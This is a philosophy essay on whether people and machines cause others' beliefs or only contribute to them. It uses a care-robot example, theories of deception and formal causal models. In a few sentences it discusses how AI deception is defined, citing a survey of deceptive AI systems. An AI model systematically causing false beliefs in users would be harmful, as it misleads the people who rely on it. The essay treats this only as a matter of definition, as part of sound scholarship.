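# Can People and Machines Cause Others to Believe Things, or Only Contribute to Their Beliefs?

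## What does it mean to deny that one agent can cause another's belief?

People get a large share of their beliefs from what others tell them. A doctor reports a test result, or a colleague mentions that the meeting has moved, and the listener usually believes it. English speakers ordinarily describe such exchanges in causal terms, saying that one person convinced another, talked her into something, or made her believe it. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether outside influences cause what a person accepts as true. The question also has practical importance because robots and chatbots tell people things too, and people often believe them.

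One answer is the contribution claim, which is that agents, human or artificial, never strictly cause another's belief and only contribute causally to a belief the other person forms. Someone who holds it accepts that speakers affect their hearers, and denies only that those effects amount to causing the belief. The claim has no canonical statement. Its parts appear in ancient writing on fate and in modern work on language, knowledge and law, and a writer who supplies one part need not accept the rest.

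A small example will do for most of what follows. A care robot tells Ana that the pharmacy is shut. She trusts the robot, has seen nothing to the contrary, and comes to believe that the pharmacy is shut. Did the robot cause her belief, or did it only contribute to it? (Whether the pharmacy really is shut makes no difference to that question, though it matters a good deal to whether anyone has deceived her.)

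### Why the claim sounds odd, and why it sounds plausible

If the pharmacy turns out to have been open all afternoon, Ana may complain that the robot made her think it was shut. It is ordinary English to say this, and the philosopher J. L. Austin built part of his classification of speech on this way of talking in *How To Do Things with Words*. He distinguished warning, which a person does *in* saying certain words, from convincing, which a person does *by* saying them and which succeeds only if the words have the right effect on the hearer. The words need not state what the hearer comes to believe. In one of Austin's examples, a person becomes convinced of a woman's adultery on hearing someone ask her whether the handkerchief in a certain bedroom was hers.

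If "the robot convinced me" is sometimes true, and convincing someone means bringing about a belief, then bringing about beliefs is an everyday event. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that people and machines only contribute to beliefs. Austin cautioned in a footnote that words affect people in "a fundamentally different sense of cause" from physical pressure, because they work through the conventions of language and through one person's influence on another. But he still wanted to use the word "cause" for speech, and he suspected that influence between persons was its original meaning.

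The claim looks more plausible when we consider a second listener. Suppose Ana's neighbour has just walked past the pharmacy and seen customers going in. He hears the same sentence from the same robot, understands it as well as she does, and does not believe it. The words were identical, so the difference must come from what each listener had seen and how far each trusted the robot. Austin's own account leaves room for this. He wrote that a judge who hears what someone said should be able to tell whether it was a statement or a warning, but not whether it convinced anybody. Likewise, a perfect recording of the robot's voice would not reveal that Ana believed it and her neighbour did not. It is natural to conclude that the robot contributed one part of the belief and Ana contributed the others.

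That thought dates back at least to the third century BC. Cicero reports in *On Fate* that Chrysippus, a head of the Stoic school, tried to hold both that every event has earlier causes and that what people accept as true is in their own power. Chrysippus compared the mind to a roller. Someone who pushes a roller starts it moving but does not give it the capacity to roll, which belongs to the roller's own nature. In the same way, an impression, such as the sight of an object, stamps its appearance on the mind, but assent to it remains up to the person. To assent, as defined in a University of Vermont course on classics and philosophy, is to agree that something is the case and consider it true. Chrysippus therefore distinguished two grades of cause. Assent cannot happen without an impression, which is its auxiliary and proximate cause but not its perfect and principal cause.

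If the robot's sentence replaces the impression in Chrysippus's account, the result is close to the contribution claim. It differs in that Chrysippus was discussing impressions in general, not speakers, and he still called the push a cause, though of a lesser kind.

### Belief, artificial agents and kinds of cause

To believe something, in the sense used here, is to take it to be true in a way that guides reasoning and action. Ana shows her belief by staying at home, counting her tablets to see whether they will last until tomorrow, and telling a visitor not to bother going out. Understanding the robot's sentence is not enough for belief, since the neighbour understands it without believing it, and repeating it is not enough either. Belief is also a lasting state, unlike assent, which is an event. The dispute is therefore about the cause of a change in Ana, who now believes something she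 did not believe a minute earlier.

An artificial agent is a robot or program that selects its outputs or actions in pursuit of a goal. The care robot is an agent if it chooses what to tell Ana in order to, for example, spare her a wasted walk. A paper notice on the pharmacy door could have informed her just as well, but it is not an agent because it selects nothing. Calling the robot an agent does not settle whether it has a mind. *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Thormann, 2026) notes that it is contested whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have beliefs and intentions. The basic notions of cause do not depend on the answer, since falling rocks and frost can be causes too.

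A but-for cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. The robot's statement is a but-for cause of Ana's belief if she would have gone on assuming that the pharmacy was open had the robot said nothing and everything else been the same. The but-for test is the dominant explicit test for factual causation in the tort and criminal law of English-speaking countries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the test is appealing because it seems to isolate something people care about, which is whether an act made a difference to how the world turned out.

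This test counts many things as causes of Ana's belief. She would not have formed it if she had never learned the language, if the robot's battery had been flat, or if nobody had ever opened a pharmacy in her street. Cicero objected to a similarly broad view of causes. If whatever comes before an event counts as its cause, he argued, then a well-dressed traveller causes the highwayman to rob him of his clothes.

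A sufficient cause guarantees its effect. Whether a statement can be a sufficient cause of a belief depends largely on whether it must guarantee the belief alone. The sentence "the pharmacy is shut" guarantees nothing by itself, as the neighbour shows. But it may well be enough if Ana hears the robot, understands it, is paying attention, trusts it on such matters, and has no evidence against what it tells her. Cicero's text contains an early version of this contrast, between something without which an event cannot happen and something from which the event must follow. On the view set out there, only the second should be called a cause.

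Something contributes causally to an effect if it is one of several factors that together produce it. Being present at the time is not enough. Suppose Ana had decided at breakfast that the pharmacy must be shut because of the public holiday, and ignored the robot when it spoke. The robot's word would have been available to her as a reason, but it would not have contributed to her belief. Philosophers who study knowledge similarly distinguish having good reasons for a belief from holding the belief on the basis of those reasons. In *The interventionist account of causation and the basing relation*, McCain (2011) calls it plausible that a belief is based on a person's reasons only if they "contribute causally" to her having it. McCain is discussing how a person's own reasons relate to her own belief, so the phrase does not by itself imply anything about the person who supplied them.

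A statement that contributes to a belief is usually also a but-for cause of it, but not always. Suppose a text message from the pharmacy had reached Ana just as the robot spoke, and either one would have convinced her on its own. Without the robot's statement, she would still have believed that the pharmacy was shut. Yet it would be strange to conclude that the statement played no part, particularly since the same reasoning would rule out the text message too and leave her belief with no source.

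In the original example, which has no text message, the robot's statement contributed to Ana's belief. She would not have had the belief without it, but the statement was sufficient only against a background that she largely provided. Someone who accepts the contribution claim and someone who rejects it could agree on all of this. They disagree over the word "strictly", that is, over what a speaker would have to do beyond contributing to count as causing the belief.

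### Four arguments for the claim

There are four main arguments that the robot does not cause beliefs, and each relies on a different idea of what causing a belief requires.

According to the argument from insufficiency, which begins with the neighbour's case, no statement produces a belief by itself. The hearer must also understand it, give it some credit and lack strong evidence against it. If a cause has to guarantee its effect, the robot did not cause Ana's belief but only contributed to it.

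Another argument, the argument from reasons, concerns what a speaker gives a hearer. By telling Ana that the pharmacy was shut, the robot gave her a reason to believe it. A reason counts in favour of a belief, whereas a cause makes an event happen. According to this argument, these relations are so different that giving someone a reason is not a way of causing anything.

According to the argument from freedom, the decisive step between the robot's words and Ana's belief was her own act of accepting them. She could instead have doubted the robot, telephoned the pharmacy or kept an open mind.

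The argument from instruments is that the robot, like any machine, does what its designers, owners and operators set it up to do, much as a loudspeaker relays whatever someone says into the microphone. So if anyone caused Ana's belief, it was those people, and the robot was their means.

The arguments from insufficiency, reasons and freedom would apply equally if a nurse, rather than the robot, had told Ana that the pharmacy was shut. The argument from instruments applies only to machines. It is also in tension with the other three, because anyone who says that the robot's makers caused Ana's belief accepts that people can cause beliefs. Someone could consistently accept the argument from instruments and reject the contribution claim for humans.

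### What hangs on the answer

The disagreement over parts of the contribution claim may turn out to be only about the word "cause". Cicero thought the ancient dispute about assent was verbal in this way. He judged that Chrysippus and his opponents, once they had spelled out their views, held the same position and differed only in how they described it. Still, "cause" appears in definitions and rules that people use for other purposes, and changing its meaning has consequences there.

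The denial most obviously affects what counts as deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to deceive someone is to intentionally cause her to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. If agents only contribute to beliefs, and "cause" has the same strict sense in this definition, then nobody has ever deceived anybody by telling a lie. Causation matters even more in defining deception by machines, because it is unclear whether they intend anything. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of the risks from deceptive AI systems, therefore focuses on the systematic way a system causes false beliefs, without strictly requiring that the system have the goal of producing them. That definition would apply to no system if systems never cause beliefs.

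The other case concerns blame. Suppose the pharmacy was open, but Ana believed the robot and went a night without her heart tablets. People often blame someone for a harm because he caused it, and courts often make liability depend on causation. The company that built the robot might therefore prefer to say that the robot only contributed some information and that Ana formed the belief, which can seem to excuse whoever misinformed her. Saying that the robot caused her belief raises a different worry, because it can seem to take her own judgement away from her. Cicero reports that some ancient philosophers argued that if causes outside a person settle what she assents to, neither her assent nor her action is in her power, and it is unjust to praise or punish her for either.

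Neither inference is automatic. Being morally responsible for something, in the sense of being open to praise or blame for it, is different from having caused it. If the pharmacy had misprinted its own opening hours and a nurse had read them out to Ana in good faith, the nurse might have caused a false belief and still deserve no blame for it.

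## Do definitions of deception require causing a belief?

A lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Suppose a nurse knows that the pharmacy is open but tells Ana's neighbour that it is shut, hoping he will believe her. He doesn't, because he has just seen customers going in. The nurse has lied to him but has not deceived him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this by calling "deceive" an achievement or success verb, meaning that it applies only if a particular result follows. "Lie" is not such a verb, because the traditional definition of lying requires an insincere statement and an intention that the hearer believe it, but does not require that the hearer actually believe it.

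The contribution claim therefore does not undermine the idea that people lie to one another. It poses more of a problem for the idea that they deceive one another, because the traditional definition of deception relies on the word "cause".

It is hard to define deception without such a link between the deceiver and the belief. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (Heidenreich, 2016) reviews a definition that omits it, which O'Neill proposed in 2003. On that definition, one person deceives another about something if he intends her to believe it, he thinks it false, and she believes it. Suppose the nurse plans to tell Ana the lie but falls asleep first, and Ana finds an out-of-date notice and concludes that the pharmacy is shut. All three conditions hold, but the nurse has not deceived her. Some link is needed, and philosophers disagree about what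 it must be.

### Chisholm and Feehan's eight forms

The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan set out an unusually broad scheme in their 1977 paper "The Intent to Deceive". They separated deception by commission, in which the deceiver causes or prevents a change, from deception by omission, in which he lets things happen without intervening. They also separated positive deception, which leaves the victim with a false belief, from negative deception, which leaves her without a true one. In each case her beliefs may either change or stay the same, which makes eight forms. Most of the examples below come from the encyclopedia, but the one about the nurse and Ana is new.

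| Result for the victim | By commission | By omission |
|---|---|---|
| Positive: she gains a false belief | A man packs a bag as if for a holiday, so that a thief will think he is leaving | An employee knows that the chief executive was forced out, and lets a colleague believe a news story about ill health |
| Positive: she keeps a false belief | Ana begins to doubt that the pharmacy is shut, and the nurse shows her a forged notice | A parent does not correct a child's belief in Santa Claus |
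| Negative: she loses a true belief | Someone deliberately distracts a forgetful person, who loses a memory for good | Someone sees that a distraction is about to have this effect and does not prevent it |
| Negative: she fails to gain a true belief | Someone hides the page of the newspaper that reports a distant earthquake | Someone who knows about the earthquake does not mention it |

Only two of the eight forms consist in causing a person to have or keep a false belief. The negative forms are the most disputed, and James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, thinks they may not be deception at all. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga, and hiding a newspaper from someone leaves them ignorant without giving them a false belief. Chisholm and Feehan admitted that Augustine and Aquinas did not call hiding the truth deception.

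The but-for test alone does not separate the two columns. If the parent had spoken up, the child would perhaps have stopped believing in Santa Claus, so the parent's silence may pass the test just as a lie would. Chisholm and Feehan did use but-for language for cases like the forged notice, in which the victim would have given up her false belief "but for the act" of the deceiver. The cases in the right-hand column involve no such act.

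A speaker in *The Snakish Cunning of the Saints*, a philosophical dialogue, uses this distinction to settle who produces the belief, but neither half of his argument is convincing. He says that a liar makes people believe something false and gives them no choice, whereas someone who merely deceives lets them make the error themselves. He therefore accepts something like the contribution claim for deceiving but denies it for lying. Yet the neighbour heard a lie and easily rejected it, and the man with the bag, who told no lie, did much more than let the thief make a mistake.

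Chisholm and Feehan went further than most philosophers in allowing that people can deceive by accident. In the encyclopedia's example, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians". She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul comes to believe the talk is about C. S. Lewis. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul without deceiving him, since she did not intend the mistake. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, calls this the traditional view and proposes to look at the function of the behaviour instead of the intention behind it, an approach that also appeals to people writing definitions for AI systems. The two sides disagree about intention, but both assume that Steffi caused Paul's false belief.

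### "Causing" and "contributing causally"

Chisholm and Feehan's paper uses the phrase "contribute causally" in its definition of asserting, which Mahon quotes in *Contemporary Approaches to the Philosophy of Lying*. The phrase could easily be misread as the contribution claim. On their account, a speaker asserts something when he states it in conditions that he thinks justify the hearer in believing both that he accepts it and that he "intends to contribute causally" to the hearer's believing that he accepts it. The speaker therefore means to contribute to a belief about his own opinion. If the nurse asserts to Ana that the pharmacy is shut, the phrase covers Ana's belief that the nurse thinks it is shut.

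Two pages earlier, in their definition of stating, the speaker utters an expression "with the intention of causing" the hearer to believe that he meant it in a standard sense. Mahon quotes both definitions without explaining the change of verb. The hearer's share in forming the belief does not seem to explain why one definition uses "contribute" and the other "causing". Whether Ana thinks the nurse sincere depends partly on her opinion of the nurse, but whether she grasps which sense the nurse intended depends just as much on her knowledge of English.

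Chisholm and Feehan's description of the victim of positive deception is more telling. They say he "has been caused to add to his stock of false beliefs". No liar's victim could fit that description if agents never caused beliefs. Chisholm and Feehan evidently saw no conflict between causing a belief and contributing causally to one, and they don't claim in these passages that people can only contribute.

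### The scheme in a logic of action

Sakama and Caminada (2010), in *The Many Faces of Deception*, translated the scheme into a formal language, and in doing so had to choose an exact expression for what a deceiver does. They used a modal logic, which is ordinary logic with added operators, in this case for action and belief. Write $B_a\,p$ for "$a$ believes that $p$", $C_{ab}\,p$ for "$a$ tells $b$ that $p$", and $E_a\,p$ for "$a$ brings it about that $p$". In Heidenreich's account of their work, the formula for the most familiar kind of deception is:

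$B_a \neg p \wedge C_{ab}\,p \rightarrow E_a B_b\,p$

If $a$ believes that $p$ is false and tells $b$ that $p$, then $a$ brings it about that $b$ believes $p$. The other formulas come from small substitutions. Replacing $E_a$ ("$a$ brings it about that") with $F_a$ ("$a$ lets it be the case that") covers a belief that $b$ already had and keeps. Replacing $B_b\,p$ with $\neg B_b \neg p$ covers the negative forms, in which $b$ ends up without the true belief that $p$ is false. The formulas for deception by omission replace "$a$ tells $b$ that $p$" with "$a$ does not tell $b$ that $p$ is false". Some of these formulas still use "brings it about", so in the formal version a speaker can bring about a belief by saying nothing, whereas in the encyclopedia's wording he only allows it.

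For Heidenreich, a speaker "brings it about" that someone believes something even if that person simply takes the speaker's word for it. Heidenreich explains the operator by saying that the agent is the decisive factor in the outcome, which sounds more demanding than the example suggests. In the example, a friend tells a customer who is looking round a flat that the estate agent is an expert, and the friend has thereby brought it about that the customer believes this.

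Sakama and Caminada add that deception, on their account, is a form of nonmonotonic reasoning about causation, meaning that new information can make it right to withdraw a conclusion. For example, if we knew only that the nurse said the pharmacy was shut, we might conclude that she brought about a belief in her listener. If we then learned that the listener had just watched customers go in, we would withdraw that conclusion. Such a logic can treat statements as normally bringing about beliefs without implying that they guarantee them, so the argument from insufficiency does not count against it.

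As Heidenreich points out, the formulas require the speaker to say something and the hearer to end up believing it, but they do not require that she believe it because of any evidence he gave her. A surgeon who announced that there were vampires in England while implanting that belief in the patient's brain would seem to satisfy the first formula.

### Vampires in England

The philosophical literature contains a case similar to the surgeon's. Andrew knows that there are no vampires in England but wants Ben to believe that there are. In one version, Andrew operates on Ben's brain, drugs him, or gives him an electric shock, and Ben wakes up with the belief. In another, Andrew gets Ben to read someone else's book that purports to prove that the vampires exist, and Ben is convinced. In a third, Andrew writes the book himself, and Ben reads it and is convinced. The encyclopedia, drawing on a 1976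 article by Gary Fuller, presents the objection that Andrew deceives Ben only when he writes the book.

The philosopher Thomas Carson's definition does not make these distinctions. In his 2010 version, one person deceives another if and only if he "intentionally causes" her to believe, or to go on believing, something false that he does not himself believe to be true. His later overview, *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, similarly defines deception as "roughly" a matter of intentionally causing someone to have false beliefs. (The encyclopedia also attributes to Carson a stricter version, in which the deceiver must know or believe that the belief is false. If someone who has no idea whether a bridge is safe persuades a friend that it is, and it is not, that is deception under the 2010 version but not under the stricter one.) Neither version restricts how the deceiver causes the belief,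 so as written, both make Andrew a deceiver in all three cases.

In *A Definition of Deceiving*, Mahon (2007) rejected six earlier definitions, including Chisholm and Feehan's, and amended Fuller's. Mahon defines deceiving as intentionally causing another person to have or keep a false belief, which the deceiver knows or truly believes to be false, by bringing about evidence on which that person bases the belief. The operation does not count as deception under this definition because Ben has no evidence for his new belief. The borrowed book does not count either because, although Ben reasons from evidence of a sort, Andrew did not bring it about.

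So the evidence condition serves two purposes. Mahon stresses that deceiving "must involve the agency of the deceived person", which surgery does not. Heidenreich says that the condition secures the agency of the deceiver, and illustrates this with another case from the flat viewing. The estate agent dresses like an expert in order to mislead, but the customer believes in his expertise solely because a friend vouched for him. The customer could have noticed the costume, but it played no part in his belief, so the agent has not deceived him. Similarly, someone can have a reason available for a belief without believing for that reason.

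Mahon's definition clearly settles the surgery case, but how it applies to the borrowed book is much less certain. If Andrew hands Ben the book and says that it changed his own mind, his recommendation is evidence that he produced, so Mahon can say that Andrew deceived Ben. If Andrew silently leaves the book on Ben's bedside table, the answer depends on whether putting a book where someone will find it counts as "bringing about" evidence. In *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception*, Wehofsits (2023) offers a definition of deception by communication that instead requires the deceiver to *provide* what she believes to be fake or insufficient evidence. Someone who hands over a worthless book by another author seems to do that.

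The book cases matter less to the contribution claim than they might appear to. Ben reads, weighs what he reads and makes up his mind in the same way whoever the author is, so if the borrowed book is not deception, the reason is how little Andrew did.

### Convincing someone, or merely causing a belief

Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, starts from two rough descriptions of deception: intentionally convincing another person of a falsehood, and intentionally causing false beliefs in another person. Most definitions use something like the second. Cohen argues that this includes too much, and that adding a clause to exclude surgery would not fix it, because many of the cases it wrongly includes do engage the victim's judgement.

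In one of Cohen's examples, a drug company makes its tranquillisers blue. People associate blue with calm more than they do orange, so the public comes to think the blue pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones, although the active ingredient is the same. In another, a homeowner who wants more than the market price makes the house smell of fresh pine, having read that this works, and buyers overestimate what the house is worth. Both the company and the homeowner intended people to form a false belief, and people did. But a pill has to be some colour, he says, and no colour is untruthful. The buyer saw the house as it was, and can keep the pine scent after moving in. If the seller had concealed a defect or answered a question falsely, that would have been deception.

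Cohen's explanation is that colour and scent communicate no proposition, nothing that could be true or false. He allows that a person can deceive without speaking. The man who packs his bag in full view conveys that he is about to travel, because people commonly take packing to mean that. Cohen also counts a true remark as communicating a falsehood if it conventionally implies something false. But nobody takes blue to mean "stronger than the orange ones". He puts the contrast in terms of form and content. Manipulation of the pine-scent kind interferes with how a person's judgement works, while deception leaves judgement working normally and gives it bad data.

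One objection is that the company does not tell its customers why the pills are blue, and they might feel cheated if they knew. Cohen replies that truthful communication does not generally oblige anyone to disclose their motives. That seems right for colour schemes, but less obviously right for a seller who chose a scent because it makes buyers misjudge the price.

*Deceiving versus manipulating* (Fallis 2024) argues that non-deceptive manipulation is even more common than Cohen suggests. It defines deception in terms of evidence, whereas Cohen's definition is based on communication. Fallis's view is compatible with Mahon's on this point. The smell of pine is not evidence that a house is worth more, even if it makes people think so.

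The traditional definition can be defended by denying that an act must be either manipulative or deceptive but not both. The strongest argument for the new category is that an act which compromises the victim's reasoning is manipulative and not deceptive, while an act which gives her misleading evidence that justifies her false belief is deceptive and not manipulative. But a salesman may keep a customer up until midnight so that she stops thinking clearly, and then show her a forged survey. He has both compromised her reasoning and given her false evidence, and it would be odd if doing the first meant that he had not deceived her. Cohen himself leans towards treating deception as a kind of manipulation, so on his own view, showing that the pine scent is manipulative cannot settle whether it is also deceptive. He has to rely on the claim that the scent communicates nothing false, and a traditionalist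 can say that this is irrelevant, because the seller set out to make people believe something false about the house and succeeded, and it is natural to say that she fooled them.

Intuitions about the pills and the pine scent conflict, so those cases alone can't settle the dispute. The surgery case is harder for the traditionalist. If intentionally causing a false belief is enough for deception, then Andrew deceives Ben by operating on him, and few people would describe it that way.

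### Causing a belief through someone's judgement

Surgery is a very clear case of one agent causing another's belief. Andrew does not need Ben's trust or attention, and nothing Ben knows about England can prevent the belief. Yet Mahon and Cohen both refuse to call this deception. If they are right, a person is deceived only if her own judgement is part of how the deceiver's action leads to her belief.

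Mahon's definition says that the deceiver causes Ana's belief *by* bringing about the evidence on which she bases it. Her judgement has to be involved, and a supporter of the contribution claim may take this as a sign that the deceiver supplies some material and Ana does the rest. But on Mahon's definition, her reasoning is the means by which the deceiver causes the belief. Cohen goes further and restricts deception to cases in which the communicated falsehood is the *direct* cause of the false belief. So when he contrasts convincing people with merely causing them to believe things, he is treating convincing as a special kind of causing.

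Suppose that strictly causing a belief meant bypassing judgement. To meet Mahon's definition, a deceiver would then have to bypass Ben's judgement and give him evidence to judge in the same act, which nobody could do. Supporters of the contribution claim do better to say that "cause" has a weaker sense in these definitions, one that contributing through evidence can meet. Deception then remains possible, and Ana can truly say that a lying nurse deceived her, but the contribution claim no longer weakens her complaint.

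The operation is still a problem for the general claim, because Andrew seems to strictly cause Ben's belief. The supporter could limit the claim to communication. Or she could argue that Andrew also only contributes, because the operation depends on what Ben already understands, such as what a vampire is and where England is. By that standard, though, a lit match only contributes to a fire, because the fire also needs oxygen and fuel.

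## Is a contributing cause any less a cause?

The argument from insufficiency relies on Ana's neighbour, who heard the same sentence as Ana but did not believe it. Few people would deny that hearing a statement does not guarantee believing it. But it is doubtful whether this shows that the sentence did not cause Ana's belief.

If a cause must guarantee its effect unaided, then a lit match only contributes to a fire, and only the whole situation, including the oxygen and fuel, causes it. A virus would only contribute to an illness, because some people are immune, and an arsonist would only contribute to the fire he sets. By this standard, people and machines do only contribute to others' beliefs, but only because almost nothing counts as a cause. The claim therefore doesn't distinguish telling Ana something from setting a fire in her home.

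Causes often leave something to chance. Smoking causes lung cancer, though many lifelong smokers never get it. So a statement could cause Ana's belief even if no list of facts about her would make that belief certain. Someone might object that a lit match, by contrast, has to start a fire once the oxygen and dry fuel are in place. They may be right about the difference, but their objection depends on hearers being free to withhold belief, not on statements needing other conditions to produce it.

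Which cause we pick out depends on which cases we compare. The philosopher J. L. Mackie suggested in 1974 that "What caused this explosion?" is short for a question about what made the difference between this occasion and others, within a certain range, on which nothing exploded. Schaffer quotes the passage in *Causal Contextualism* in arguing that causal claims depend on context. If we compare Ana just before the robot spoke with Ana just after, her trust is the same at both times, so the statement makes the difference. If we compare Ana with her neighbour, the statement is the same for both, so the difference has to lie in them. This second comparison could not have picked out the statement whatever its effect, so it doesn't show that the statement was not a cause. By the same reasoning, a wet haystack that survived a lit match would show that a match did not cause another haystack to burn.

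### A necessary part of a sufficient set

Mackie had already proposed in the 1960s that a cause is typically an INUS condition, meaning an *insufficient* but *non-redundant* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the effect. The robot's statement fits this definition. It is insufficient on its own, as the neighbour shows, but sufficient in combination with Ana's understanding of the sentence, her attention, her trust and her lack of contrary evidence. It is non-redundant because, without it, the other conditions would have left her assuming that the pharmacy was open. The combination is unnecessary because a notice on the pharmacy door might have convinced her instead.

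On Mackie's account, then, being insufficient alone is part of what makes something an ordinary cause, so it can hardly disqualify the robot.

Legal theorists have a closely related test for particular events, the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"), which Richard Wright developed in the 1980s. A condition is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to some set of conditions that were actually present and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without it. The robot's statement passes this test for the reasons just given.

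The NESS test gives a different result from the but-for test when there is a second speaker. Suppose another neighbour, who has not been past the pharmacy, tells Ana at the same moment as the robot that it is shut, and she trusts them both. As with the text message from the pharmacy, neither statement is a but-for cause. But we can form a set of conditions that includes the robot's statement and leaves out the neighbour's. This set is sufficient for Ana's belief, and would not be sufficient without the robot's statement. The same is true of the neighbour's statement if we leave out the robot's, so both are causes on the NESS test.

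Like the but-for test, the NESS test counts background conditions, such as Ana's knowledge of the language, as causes. A supporter of the contribution claim could therefore accept that the robot's statement is a cause in this undemanding sense but insist that she meant something stronger by "strictly cause". To assess this reply, we need to know whether ordinary causes have a stronger relation to their effects that statements lack.

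### Ana's belief in equations

A structural causal model describes a situation with variables and with equations that fix the values of some variables from the values of others. To find out what would have happened if things had been different, we set one variable to a new value by hand, leave the other equations alone, and work out the result. Ana's case needs four variables, each of which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no":

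- $B$: Ana believes that the pharmacy is shut
- $T$: Ana trusts the people and machines around her on such matters
- $R$: the robot says that the pharmacy is shut
- $N$: the second neighbour says the same

The equation for her belief, with $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", is:

$B = T \wedge (R \vee N)$

Ana believes it if she is trusting and the robot, the neighbour or both tell her. In the original story the neighbour says nothing, so $T = 1$, $R = 1$ and $N = 0$, which gives $B = 1 \wedge (1 \vee 0) = 1$. Setting $R$ to 0 gives $B = 1 \wedge (0 \vee 0) = 0$, so the robot's statement is a but-for cause of the belief. Setting $T$ to 0 instead also gives $B = 0$, so Ana's trust is a but-for cause too, and one does not exclude the other.

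If the neighbour speaks too, then $N = 1$. Setting $R$ to 0 gives $B = 1 \wedge (0 \vee 1) = 1$, and she still believes it. The same happens if we silence the neighbour and leave the robot talking, so only her trust is still a but-for cause.

One could object that the equation assumes too much, because it makes Ana's belief certain as soon as she trusts someone who speaks. But we can add a further variable, $U$, for anything else on which her belief depends, including chance:

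$B = T \wedge (R \vee N) \wedge U$

Ana did come to believe that the pharmacy was shut, so $U$ must have been 1, and every result above stays the same when $U$ is held at 1. The robot's statement can therefore be a but-for cause of her belief even if the statement and her trust together are not enough to produce that belief.

(Researchers have extended such models into "causal games", in which some variables are agents' decisions, and have used them to define deception by AI systems.)

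### A cause, or part of a cause?

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition in 2001 that, like the NESS test, counts both statements as causes. On their definition, an event can be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it, provided that the effect depends on it under some suitable change to the other variables. We may imagine, for example, that the neighbour had kept quiet. With $N$ set to 0, Ana believes if the robot speaks and does not believe if it is silent, so $R = 1$ is a cause of $B = 1$. The same reasoning with the robot silenced makes $N = 1$ a cause. (A further condition excludes changes that would create a dependence where the real events contained none. Halpern and Pearl tightened it in 2005, but both statements still pass.)

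*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) replaced this with a stricter rule, under which we may freeze other variables only at the values they actually had. The neighbour did speak, so $N$ must stay at 1 when we test the robot. Silencing the robot then changes nothing, so $R = 1$ is not a cause. Silencing both removes the belief, but silencing either alone does not. The cause is therefore the pair, $R = 1$ *and* $N = 1$, and each statement is only part of a cause.

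The 2015 version of the definition gives a precise sense in which a speaker can contribute to a belief without causing it, but not in the cases the contribution claim relies on. The second speaker reduces the robot's statement to part of a cause. When the robot speaks alone, its statement is a full cause, even though it needs Ana's trust. Halpern's example is a forest fire. If the fire needed both a lightning strike and a dropped match, each is a cause on all versions of the definition. If either would have been enough, each is only part of a cause on the 2015 version. The contribution claim relies on cases like the fire that needed both, because the hearer supplies something the speaker needs.

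Being part of a cause is also more significant than it sounds. Halpern remarks that what people ordinarily call causes are often parts of causes on his definition, and he shows that adding detail to a model can turn a part back into a cause. Suppose we care how Ana came by her belief, perhaps because she is surer of something she has heard twice. We could then add separate variables for hearing it from the robot alone, from the neighbour alone and from both. She heard it from both, so the first two variables are 0. If we hold them at 0 and suppose the robot had said nothing, the third becomes 0 too. Ana then doesn't form the belief, so the robot's statement is a cause again. The test is slightly artificial, because if the robot had said nothing, Ana would have heard it from the neighbour alone. Halpern still considers the result a merit of his definition, arguing that anyone who includes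 such variables evidently cares about the mechanism. Whether a statement counts as a cause or as part of one therefore depends partly on how much detail someone uses to describe the case.

Timing matters too. Suppose the robot speaks first, and Ana already believes the pharmacy is shut when the neighbour tells her the same thing a minute later. The robot's statement is still not a but-for cause, because the neighbour would have convinced her anyway. In a well-known philosophical example with the same structure, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Halpern handles this by adding a variable for whether Billy's rock hits the bottle. The corresponding variable for Ana is whether she acquires the belief from the neighbour. She did not, so its value is 0. If we hold it at 0 and silence the robot, she never forms the belief. So the robot's statement is a full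 cause, even on the stricter definition, and the neighbour's is not even part of a cause.

The formal models and the legal test largely agree about examples like these. In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) gives a definition of causation based on the NESS test and conditions under which it is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition. All of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions.

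### How much does each factor contribute?

People who say that a speaker "only contributed" sometimes have a quantity in mind, as if the robot supplied a modest share of the belief and Ana supplied the rest. The best-known attempt to put a number on this comes from Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, who build on the 2001 definition. If something is not a cause of an outcome, its degree of responsibility is 0. If it is a cause, its degree is

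$\dfrac{1}{k+1}$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other variables that we would have to change before the outcome depended on it. When the robot and the neighbour both speak, we have to change one thing, the neighbour's statement, before the belief depends on the robot. So $k = 1$ and the robot's degree is 1/2. The belief depends on Ana's trust already, so $k = 0$ and the degree is 1.

| Factor | But-for cause | Cause (2001 definition) | Cause (2015 definition) | Degree of responsibility |
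|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot's statement, neighbour silent | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Robot's statement, neighbour speaks at the same time | No | Yes | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Ana's trust, in either case | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |

Chockler and Halpern's main illustration is an election. If Mr B beats Mr G by 11 votes to 0, five other people would have to change sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If he wins 6–5, every vote for him is decisive, so each of his voters has a degree of 1. Ana's informants would have lower degrees than voters in a unanimous election of the same size, because a single informant is enough to convince her. If eleven people told her at the same time that the pharmacy was shut, ten would have to be silent before the eleventh made a difference, so each would have a degree of 1/11.

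These numbers measure how much backup each cause had, not its share in producing the belief. With the robot and the neighbour both speaking, the degrees are 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2. Nor does the table show that Ana did twice as much as the robot. Her trust and her knowledge of the language each have a degree of 1 because nothing was available to replace them. The neighbour's remark halves the robot's degree without changing what the robot said or how Ana took it.

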